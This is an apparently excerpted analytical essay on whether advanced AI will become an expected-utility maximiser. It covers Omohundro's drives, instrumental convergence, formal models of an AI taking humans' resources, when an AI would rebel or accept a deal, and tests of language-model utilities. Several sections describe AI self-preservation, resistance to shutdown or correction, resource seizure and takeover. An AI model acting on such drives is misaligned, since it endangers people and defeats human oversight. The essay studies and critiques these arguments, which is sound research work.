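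Thornley's main example is completeness. Suppose an AI that allocates a hospital's budget has no preference between saving two children and saving eight elderly patients, or between saving the two children and saving seven elderly patients, but prefers saving eight elderly patients to saving seven. The AI is not indifferent between the children and the eight, because it would then have to prefer the children to the seven. It might give up the plan that saves eight for the one that saves the children, and then give that up for the plan that saves seven, which is worse than the plan it started with.

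Thornley's remedy is a rule against choosing any option that is worse than one already turned down. Having given up the plan that saves eight, the AI refuses the plan that saves seven and stays with the children. The rule makes its choice depend on the past, which the separability premise forbids. But unlike the player who leaves the Allais switch alone while wishing to move it, the AI never has to act against its preferences, because it has no preference for saving the seven over the children.

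Omohundro's paper offers a possible reply with the example of a couple who waste their free time arguing about how to spend it, when a compromise would leave both better off. An AI with gaps in its preferences might act like a committee of two members who can each veto any change. Suppose one proposal would make the first member gain 10 units of what she values and the second lose 1 unit of what he values, and another proposal would do the reverse. Each member vetoes the proposal that would leave them worse off, so neither passes. If they agree to accept both, each gains 9. An AI built like this therefore has some reason to settle on a common scale, but only if it can foresee both decisions and hold its parts to the agreement. However, Omohundro thinks some structures might keep diverse preferences stable.

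Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works for his purpose, which is predicting behaviour. He finds the gap in premise 2 in continuity, for which nobody has produced a money pump. He imagines an AI that assigns infinite badness to infinitely many people suffering. It would pay the same penny to remove a 10% risk of this outcome as to remove a 0.01% risk. This looks extravagant, but it is not a certain loss, because each penny reduces a risk the AI cares about. Bales suggests treating continuity as a simplifying assumption, or using a weaker model without it. This weakens the overall argument only modestly, since a machine that satisfied the other three axioms would still be highly constrained.

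### Route one: designers build it in

Engineers can make premise 3 true of a particular machine by designing it to maximize expected utility, as Russell and Norvig recommended. Some still pursue this aim. For example, *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes using the axioms to evaluate and train AI models. If training removes every violation, the model's choices satisfy the chosen axioms without anyone having to specify its utility function.

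The method works with a finite list of choices. Twenty options make 190 pairs to compare, but a million make about 500 billion, so a model could pass every test and still have inconsistent preferences among options that weren't tested. *Revealed Rationality* also notes that continuity places no constraint on preferences over a finite set of options, so such tests could not detect the violation that Bales describes.

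In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton question whether designers should aim for expected utility at all. They argue that rational agents need not comply with expected utility theory, and that the theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. They would rather have AI systems meet standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Their argument removes one reason for designing machines to follow the theory, because a machine with gaps in its preferences is not necessarily irrational.

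Even if rationality does not require machines to maximise expected utility, self-correction or competition could still turn them into maximisers. Russell and Norvig also changed their advice. In the 2020 edition of their textbook, they warn against giving machines a fixed objective and recommend that machines remain uncertain about what people want.

### Route two: the system corrects itself

Omohundro relied mainly on self-correction, and the idea is still current. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, perhaps by learning to edit their own internal numbers, but that they may not improve in ways people would like.

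In *AI prediction case study 5*, part of a paper for a 2012 conference, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examine Omohundro's argument. They accept that an AI could develop the drives he describes, because each step helps it achieve its goal. They find much less support for his claim that almost any advanced AI would. People are intelligent and have goals, yet they do not maximise expected utility, and many make no effort to become more rational.

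A commenter on the post replied that people who give up some rationality for pleasure are no counterexample, because rationality is a means to other things. In the commenter's analogy, people who spend money on trips to Tahiti may still have earned it in order to spend it. Another commenter pointed out that people have short lives and learn slowly, while most AIs would not face these limits. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the drive depend on what an agent gives up to correct itself and what the correction achieves.

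An AI may gain little by removing an inconsistency. Armstrong and colleagues note that people fall for extended warranties but don't lose money repeatedly to the same trick. If an inconsistency costs an AI $10 a year, and finding and removing it would take $1,000 of computing, the AI would need a century to recover the expense. A perfect maximiser would dislike even this small loss, but the AI is not yet a perfect maximiser.

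An AI that turns itself into an expected-utility maximiser may also lose some of its values. Armstrong and colleagues call expected-utility maximisers "totalitarian", because such agents sacrifice anything missing from the utility function for the smallest gain in what it contains. Suppose an AI avoids lying because of a habit it does not fully understand. If it writes itself a utility function that leaves out honesty, it will start to lie whenever lying helps. An AI that foresaw this might decide not to change. Omohundro expected machines to examine themselves carefully before making changes, which would prevent some of these losses. But a careful machine might also conclude that it did not understand itself well enough to proceed.

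Bales finds a similar drawback in fixing circular preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A, and its predecessor will regard this as paying to make things worse. As with Savage's choices at lunch, the inconsistency does not determine which preference to give up.

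The legal scholar Peter Salib questions whether AIs would improve themselves at all. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2026) argues that an AI that could improve itself has reason to fear more capable systems, for reasons like those that count against people building very capable AI. The objection assumes Omohundro's drives, since only an AI that protects itself and its goals would be afraid. It applies best to large changes with unpredictable effects, whereas an AI that noticed its probabilities for heads and tails added up to 130% could correct them at little risk to anything it valued.

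### Route three: training and competition

An AI might become coherent without intending to, if developers keep the systems that perform well and discard those that waste resources. Bales thinks this process deserves more attention than self-modification. People work to make systems more capable, markets favour the best ones, and AIs increasingly help to train other AIs.

He doubts that the pressure leads all the way to coherence. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Let three directors rank three plans:

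- Alice: Z, then X, then Y
- Bob: X, then Y, then Z
- Carol: Y, then Z, then X

When a board decides by majority vote, a majority can prefer X to Y, a majority Y to Z, and a majority Z to X. Boards have kept majority voting anyway, presumably because few people manage to exploit it or because its benefits are worth the risk. Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. An intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so it has more opportunities to be inconsistent.

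Protection from money pumps is also less useful than it sounds. Fraudsters usually succeed by lying, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. Both methods work on people without circular preferences. A developer might therefore do better to teach an AI about finance than to make its preferences perfectly consistent.

The comparison with company boards may understate the pressure on AI, because developers run many copies of the same system. If a million copies each lost a penny on each of a thousand trades a day, together they would lose $10 million a day. The system's owners would certainly fix that, but they could do so by blocking that particular trade, leaving the system's other inconsistencies in place.

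Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete coherence probably outweigh the benefits. He accepts a weaker claim, that training will push advanced AI towards expected-utility maximisation, most strongly in situations it meets often and where others are likely to exploit it. This claim is much easier to defend than the original premise, and it is close to Yudkowsky's own qualified wording. But it is less useful to anyone worried about rare, high-stakes decisions, where the AI's behaviour could be furthest from expected-utility maximisation.

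### Does the model predict anything?

Even if the argument succeeded up to this point, premise 6 would face the objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of everything a machine does in its lifetime and 0 to every other history, the machine has maximised it, even if it only twitched. Saying that an AI maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour. The claim becomes a prediction only if there is some limit on what the utility function can be about, such as games won or money earned, and the coherence argument does not supply that limit.

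Armstrong and colleagues point out that most people also assume an AI's goals will be much simpler than human morality. Omohundro's conclusions about resources and self-protection are plausible for an AI with a simple goal, such as winning chess games, but they might be false or harmless for one with goals as complicated as a decent person's. Coherence does not support the assumption, since complicated goals can be just as coherent.

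They also suggest treating the model as economists treat supply and demand curves. Real buyers and sellers do not behave exactly as the curves imply, but the curves give economists a starting point. Likewise, someone proposing a new kind of AI could be asked to explain how and why it would depart from Omohundro's model. This use of the model is sensible and does not require believing that all advanced AIs will converge on it.

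### The model in a 2026 survey

By 2026 a survey could present the utility maximiser as one model of an agent among others. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, describes two views of what an agent is. One, from economics, is the familiar Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility. Levine gives two reasons to expect real agents to fit this view. Competition may weed out agents that can be exploited, and developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward.

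He qualifies the model by noting that no real agent has the unlimited computing power that exact calculation requires. He also notes, as a limit on the second reason, that an agent trained to earn a reward often fails to adopt that reward as its own goal, especially when its surroundings differ from those in training.

The alternative comes from neuroscience and treats an agent as an active predictor. Its goal is a probability distribution over the observations it would like to receive, and an observation is surprising if the goal gives it a low probability. An animal whose goal is a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising, and acts to get warm. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest value of

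expected surprise − expected information gained

where the surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability under the goal.

Suppose a robot's goal assigns a probability of 0.9 to a warm room and 0.1 to a cold one, so that warmth has a surprise of 0.105 and cold 2.303. Each action's score is its expected surprise minus the information it provides, and the robot picks the action with the lowest score. Turning on a heater makes the room warm 80% of the time and gives the robot no information, so it scores 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545. Testing the building's thermostat makes the room warm only 70% of the time, for an expected surprise of 0.765, but provides 0.3 units of information, so it scores 0.465. The robot therefore tests the thermostat, while a utility maximiser with the same goal and no later use for the information would turn on the heater.

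Without the information term, the two views agree, because minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the goal's probabilities. With the term, the agent values a change in its beliefs for its own sake. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his essay that such values do not fit the expected-utility formula, in which probabilities only weight the outcomes. He was discussing people who enjoy feeling certain, but the same applies to a machine that values learning.

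Levine also describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that supports half of the economists' picture, starting from competence instead of axioms. Suppose an AI chooses between two treatments. Treatment A cures 90% of patients with a certain gene and 20% of those without it, while treatment B cures half of both groups. As an experimenter raises the proportion of patients with the gene, a well-informed AI will switch from B to A at about 43%, where 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.57 is roughly 0.5. The switching point therefore reveals something about what the AI takes the cure rates to be. Richens and Everitt prove that, in a broad class of one-step decisions, the behavior of any agent that does nearly as well as possible under many such changes must reveal an approximately correct causal model of its environment.

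The proof assumes that the experimenter already knows the agent's utility function. Without further assumptions, nobody can work out both the utility function and the beliefs from the agent's behaviour, because different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. A robot that leaves its umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or it may not mind getting wet.

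## What the model contributed to arguments about AI risk

Knowing that an AI maximises expected utility is not enough to predict what it will do, because its utility function could be about anything. Several writers argued that its behaviour would still be partly predictable, because an AI would need much the same things to reach almost any goal.

The best-known example in these arguments is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can use almost any matter or energy to make them. Human bodies contain useful atoms, human cities use energy, and people might switch the AI off. It would therefore end up with more paperclips if it got rid of people, and it would do this if it safely could, without any hostility towards them.

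### Why different goals lead to the same means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) divides the argument into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent AI could therefore have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

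Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some goals are useful as means to so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of these goals largely matches Omohundro's drives: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He compares pursuing such goals to filing a tax return, which few people feel a drive to do but which saves them from trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

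Neither claim requires expected-utility theory. An agent has reason to stay in operation if it can plan and can tell better outcomes from worse ones. Bostrom doubted that an AI would have much reason to become fully coherent. If it doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who could exploit its inconsistent probabilities, or if it refuses to bet, it loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of correcting them.

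Expected utility matters more when the goal is limited. Bostrom argues that an AI that wanted only 32 paperclips might not stop after making them, because it could never be completely certain that it had succeeded. Suppose it is 99.9% sure, and each further check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The checks raise its chance of success by 0.0009, then 0.00009, and so on. If it gives up nothing it cares about by checking, it will keep checking and keep acquiring resources to check with.

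Putting a ceiling on utility, the most conventional answer to Pascal's mugger, does not help here because this AI's utility is already bounded, at 1 for success and 0 for failure. A small penalty does help, and if each check also lowers the AI's utility by a millionth, it will stop after three checks. It is hard for the designer to define the penalty so that it covers everything people would mind losing.

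### A formal version

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the argument mathematically. They divide a universe into regions where an agent can take actions that consume or produce resources. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

Suppose the agent does not care what happens in the region where people live. If it can extract resources there without any lasting loss, and those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan includes taking resources from that region. An agent that cares slightly about the region may still take them. For example, if it can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 110 with them, and nothing that happens in the region can reduce the total by more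 than 5, it will take them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which every region is a row of bits, each set to 0 or 1, and an agent wants as many 1s as possible. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend it to flip another bit. If people live in a region of eight bits that the agent does not care about, and there are at least eight 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns at least seven of the people's bits. If the agent does care about 1s in that region, it leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. In both cases, people who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s lose out.

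The proofs are easy, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, and their main use is to make the assumptions visible. The agent knows the result of every action, so the model contains no probabilities. It requires a ranking of outcomes but not the independence axiom, which Allais attacked. The agent values only the final state of the universe, so the model leaves out any agent that objects to killing or stealing as a means. The general theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, which could mean mining one empty mountain. The people in the toy world lose almost everything because each bit is equally useful and the agent has plenty of 0s left to flip.

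The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis by asking what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found that they would tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more options open, but would not tend towards the other items on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. But developers do not choose goals at random. An AI trained to run a business for years would have much more use for money and computers than an agent with random desires.

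### When an AI would fight

Some critics of Omohundro argued that cooperation is also useful for almost any goal, so powerful AIs would trade with people. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades only while trading yields more than taking resources. Another critic thought an AI would leave the Earth alone because space contains so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied that it could take the resources of both. A square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and an AI that always prefers more resources to fewer will collect that energy if doing so uses fewer resources than it yields.

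But an AI that tries to take everything might fail. Its decision then depends on the shape of its utility function. Imagine that people offer an AI a guaranteed 10% of all resources, and that it has a 50% chance of seizing everything and will otherwise end up with nothing. Let r be its share of all resources. If its utility is simply r, the offer is worth 0.1 and the fight 0.5, so it fights. If its utility is

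u(r) = 1 − exp(−50r)

the offer is worth 0.993 and the fight still only 0.5, so it accepts. The table shows how large a guaranteed share people would have to offer each AI to prevent a fight.

| AI's chance of winning | Utility is r | Utility is 1 − exp(−50r) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 90% | 4.6% |
| 99% | 99% | 9.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 13.8% |

Both AIs prefer more resources to fewer, and both satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The argument that advanced AIs will become coherent therefore gives no reason to expect the first kind instead of the second.

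Omohundro told his audience in 2008 that comments from Carl Shulman in particular had led him to add to his paper. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Shulman argued that the drives are less threatening when an AI might defeat humanity but cannot be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try. Its choice depends on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of winning and losing a fight. Shulman suggested that even if nobody could build a reliably safe AI, developers might reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy and by making credible promises to reward cooperation.

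Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops a similar idea into a proposal for training. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an AI's choices between gambles do not change as it gets richer. In their main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of 1 − exp(−0.01w). It sees a 50% chance that a rebellion would succeed, and only a 51% chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of about $394, or roughly ten cents a day, is still enough to stop it from rebelling. If the AI thought people had less than a 50% chance of keeping their promise, no sum would be enough. Payment would also fail to restrain an AI that was almost certain of winning.

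The rescuer who would save 400 people for certain, even when deciding for a hundred groups at once, had a utility function of this type. Forethought treats the same refusal to gamble as an advantage in an AI. If such an AI rejects a risky bet, it will still reject that bet when it or many copies of it will face independent bets of the same kind. This may be useful when nobody trusts the AI's goals, even though it seems a fault in someone trying to save lives.

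Too much caution causes other problems, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with near certainty than wait for a larger but less certain payment. A cautious AI might also see people as a threat to what it already has. A deal also requires people to trust the AI. Bostrom suggested that an AI could earn this trust by adopting promise-keeping as one of its final goals and letting others verify the change.

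A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for the proposal, *Risk averse AIs*, objected that anyone able to give an AI this attitude to risk could presumably give it better goals instead. Forethought answers that risk aversion is easier to reward accurately and that many degrees of it would work. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives this some early support. It reports that four models trained on a written description of a risk-averse character did about as well on a test of risk aversion as models trained directly on that test, and that two of the four did better than the directly trained models in unfamiliar conditions. Nobody can safely test whether such training would hold if an AI had a real chance of taking over the world.

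### Did the community imagine a machine like itself?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, notes that the paperclip maximiser closely resembles a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of welfare. Both want to fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter scores highest. Given enough power, a total utilitarian would in theory also replace human beings with matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Bostrom reasons in the same way when he estimates the lives lost with every second's delay in settling space, since he counts every unused star as waste.

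This resemblance invites the charge that the rationalists projected their own ideal onto machines and then came to fear it. The history is evidence against the simplest version of that charge. In 2004, Yudkowsky was already writing about AIs that cover the solar system with paperclips or smiley faces, four years before he told people to "shut up and multiply". Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build supercomputers. As Carlsmith acknowledges, Yudkowsky does not think human values are utilitarian, and the worry also covers AIs with messier goals, such as curing cancer.

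The charge is more convincing when applied to the shape of the imagined AI's utility function. Someone who believes that every extra life counts fully, however many people already exist, may find it natural to imagine a machine that values every extra paperclip equally. The coherence argument does not support that assumption, so the claim that an AI would risk everything for a larger share needs a separate argument about what training produces.

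Carlsmith's own criticism is that the picture leaves out how an agent treats others while pursuing what it values. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main ambition is to make paperclips, which they stack in their garages. The sect values paperclips as much as the AI does, but its neighbours have little to fear from it. The AI is frightening because it would kill people and take their property. If the sect peacefully came to own most of the galaxies and filled them with paperclips, Carlsmith would consider it a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of wrong from murder.

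Expected-utility theory can describe the sect as easily as the AI, because a full description of an outcome can include how it came about. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky replies that this sort of decency is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AIs will not acquire it by default. He may be right, but that is a claim about how AIs develop, and no theorem about coherent preferences supports or refutes it.

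### Human values as a hidden utility function

Yudkowsky also needed to say what goal a Friendly AI should have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if people were better informed, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be. It should act where those improved wishes agree.

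The proposal reverses the approach of the heuristics-and-biases programme by starting with people as they are, removing the errors and treating the remainder as what they really want. According to LessWrong's wiki, the result would then be used to generate the AI's utility function. The post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* states the underlying hypothesis that each person has some utility function that her values would converge on if she had enough time and resources to reflect.

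Yudkowsky's paper is more cautious. He writes that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions", and he uses "muddle" for wishes that contradict one another and "spread" for wishes that nobody can predict. In a message to a mailing list that June, he pointed out that the mathematics of expected utility was originally used to deduce what an agent wants from what it decides. On that view, nobody has to find a utility function inside a human brain, as long as the idealised people make consistent decisions.

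The main objection is that there may be no single answer. There is more than one way to repair circular preferences, as Bales noted about machines. If Fred prefers the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea, his favourite place depends on which preference he drops. More facts and faster thinking might not settle which one he drops, and his choice might depend on the order in which he hears the arguments.

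It is also unclear which of a person's reactions count as errors. If someone would pay the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000, an AI would have to decide whether she has failed to multiply the value of a bird by the number saved or has done what she considers her share. Choosing the first because it fits the rationalist standard would build the rationalists' ethics into the AI's account of what she wants.

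Yudkowsky's answer is to use people's own wishes to decide what counts. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims that Steve is a danger to others. But Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. The AI should not treat the murder as something Fred truly wants. This answer works well in Fred's case because he already holds the principle that condemns the act. It helps much less with the birds, where a person may never have thought about the question or may have conflicting feelings about it.

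Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results. He wanted the AI to require more agreement before doing something than before preventing something, and to stop or call a programmer if people's wishes were too chaotic. These precautions make failure less dangerous but don't settle which result is right. He also set a stricter rule for people than for machines, four years before his essays on corrupted hardware. He thought humans should not use the method on a friend beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are too fond of meddling in others' lives "for their own good".

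Carlsmith asks why the process should include all humans but no AIs, if some AIs with different values come to matter morally. Excluding them because their values would make the future worse is a risky principle, since the programmers could exclude many people on the same grounds. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects more broadly that preferences are the wrong foundation for describing what people value.

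### The argument without "utility"

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies much less on the theory of rational choice. Max Harms, who works with them at MIRI, explained its argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that October. He described intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a goal. Humans have used it to reshape the planet and have driven many other species extinct. A much more intelligent machine could do the same to humans, and nobody knows how to make sure it steers towards anything people want.

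The argument for expecting an AI's goals to be wrong draws on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sex and sweet food because both helped their ancestors pass on their genes. People now use contraception and artificial sweeteners, even though they understand why those desires evolved. Likewise, an AI rewarded whenever users give it a thumbs-up might come to want thumbs-up for their own sake, and might keep wanting them after its developers explained what they had meant. Engineers could learn from early aeroplane crashes and try again, but a mistake with superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it.

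The comparison with evolution is good evidence that a training process can produce desires other than the intended one, but weaker evidence that those desires will be insatiable. People who like sweet things eventually feel full, and few would risk their lives to get more. Harms could fairly answer that humanity transformed the planet anyway, through the combined effect of many ordinary desires.

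He still argues that any goal about the world gives an AI an instrumental reason to resist being shut down or changed, so he would train an AI to have no goal except deferring to its human operators. He calls this plan extremely dangerous too, and says that hardly anyone has tested it.

Carlsmith had already dropped the older vocabulary on purpose. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), his report on the subject, avoids relying on "utility function maximization" and gives a probability for each premise, so a reader can see exactly where she disagrees. Without the word "utility", the argument needs roughly these claims:

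1. A capable AI makes and carries out plans to bring about outcomes in the world.
2. Its developers have failed to make it want the outcomes they intended.
3. Staying in operation and gaining resources would help its plans.
4. Nothing else it cares about stops it from harming people to get them.
5. It is powerful enough to succeed.

An AI could meet all five conditions while having gaps in its preferences or making the choices that Allais defended. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* suggests that the pressure on minds to become coherent may be so weak that it often makes no difference. If so, omitting that pressure does little to weaken this version of the argument.

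However, it no longer provides a way to predict what happens when the fifth condition is uncertain. The two AIs offered 10% of all resources could both meet the first four conditions, and both had an even chance of winning a war, but one would start the war and the other would take the deal. Their utility functions show this difference, which is lost when their aims are just called "goals" or "drives".

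## Tests of whether trained AI systems fit the model

Researchers have tested whether language models have anything like a utility function by offering them many choices and checking whether the models' answers are consistent, much as psychologists did with people.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of events, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. In each question, they showed the model two events and told it to answer only "A" or "B" for the one it preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the events, to measure how often the model chose each one.

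They then gave each event a bell curve of utilities, with an average μ and a variance σ². The model should choose x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a horse averages 1 and a kayak averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the horse 84% of the time.

More capable models made more consistent choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that the researchers had left out of the fitting, more accurately for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge.

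These results concern outcomes that were sure to happen, so they test only completeness and transitivity. To test expected utility itself, Mazeika and colleagues offered models lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the possible prizes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

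A model could give consistent answers because it has learned which answers people consider sensible, such as preferring a kayak to an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models from different companies had similar utilities and suspected that overlapping training data was the cause.

### Order effects and forced choices

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference when a model must choose. Treating such cases as 50–50 improved their predictions of other choices.

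*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) partly supports this interpretation. Newer models also favoured a position or label when two portfolios were identical and the choice made no difference. But every group of models did worst on the rule that adding an option should not change a preference between the others, and the models with the strongest position or label bias broke it most often.

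Thornley's AI with gaps in its preferences might also answer "always A". A researcher could tell a gap from indifference by offering $3,100 instead of $3,000. A model that was indifferent before should now take the money, while a model with a gap might still answer "A". The sums in the GPT-4o example are too far apart for this test. Any test that accepts only "A" or "B" will make preferences look complete even if they have gaps.

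Wording seems to matter less, at least for the overall ranking. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typos, changed the labels and put the questions after long passages of code. GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But close decisions, which are the most likely to depend on wording, can change even when the correlation is high.

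### Lives, nationalities and delays

The same study also gives a test of scope. When Mazeika and colleagues varied how much of something an outcome contained, such as the number of lives saved, a logarithm often fitted the utilities well:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

On this curve, going from 2,000 to 20,000 lives adds as much utility as going from 20,000 to 200,000. The models' utility therefore rose with the number of lives, but much less than proportionally.

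It is unclear whether this curve describes how much the models value lives. The method infers the difference in utility between two outcomes mainly from how reliably a model chooses one over the other. A model that distinguishes 100 from 200 lives as reliably as 1,000 from 2,000 would produce a logarithmic curve even if its only rule was to save more people. Having models choose between lotteries over numbers of lives would be a better test.

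The logarithm also affects the study's finding that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio means that changing the nationality affects the model's choices about as much as changing the number of lives tenfold. If the number of lives has only a weak effect, a modest preference between nationalities is enough to produce a ratio of ten.

More capable models looked less coherent in their choices over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of up to five years. The more capable the model, the better its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Suppose a model values a dollar due in n months at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1n) dollars today. Then $1,200 in three months is worth $923, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are delayed by a year, the $1,200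 is worth $480 and the $1,000 is worth $455, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,200. Once the year has passed, its preference will reverse, and someone could charge it for both changes, as in Yudkowsky's two-penny scheme.

### Linda, framing and Allais

Recent models rarely make the mistake most students made about Linda, which is to rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. In the English tests in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made this mistake, and Mistral Large made it in 10% of cases. But the same models did badly on another requirement, that a probability should move steadily in one direction as the dose of its cause increases. Between 28% and 33% of their English answers went the wrong way, as did 47% of Gemini Flash 3's answers in Japanese.

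Psychology textbooks discuss the Linda problem at length, so the models may have learned to answer it correctly without becoming consistent in general. Random variation could also explain some of the reversals, since two nearly equal estimates can easily come out in the wrong order.

Framing results also suggest that models do better on familiar problems. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found framing effects in verbal scenarios, but not when the choices were stated purely as mathematics. In the mathematical version, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 always chose the risk-free option from several with the same expected value, as a slightly risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would.

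*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models' choices between gambles with those of people and of an imaginary risk-neutral maximiser. Models trained to reason step by step came close to the maximiser. Conversational models were much harder to predict with a formula from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) points out that a fitted utility function is informative only if it predicts the choices well, so calling a conversational model cautious or bold may mean little.

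A perfectly risk-neutral agent would take the chance of $27,000 in both of Yudkowsky's Allais problems, so the reasoning models should seldom make the conflicting choices there. If a model did make them, random variation in its answers could be the reason. Suppose a model's utilities slightly favour the certain $24,000 in the first problem, and it chooses that option 90% of the time. In the second problem, the probability of winning is 34% of what it was for each option, so the difference in expected utility is also 34% as large. With the same amount of random variation, the model chooses the $24,000 option 67% of the time. It will therefore show Allais's pattern, choosing the $24,000 in the first problem and the $27,000 in the second, in 30% of trials and the reverse in 7%, although its underlying utilities satisfy independence. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs.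 Paired Valuations* (2026) examines this problem in experiments on people, and it applies equally to language models, which often give different answers when asked the same question again.

### Do stated preferences affect a model's work?

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave lower rankings to hypothetical futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that an AI will protect its utility function. But such rankings are dangerous only if they influence what the models do.

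Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Fitted utilities again predicted the models' choices, matching 94.4% of the held-back answers. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese. They told the model that if its entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

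Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers instead urged a model to try especially hard, its entry beat one written without that urging 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

This result does not rule out expected-utility maximisation. If effort does not lower a model's utility and either outcome raises it, the model should do its best for both. That makes it harder to explain why urging helped, though the urging may have given the models a better idea of what the judges wanted. Developers also train models to do good work whoever benefits.

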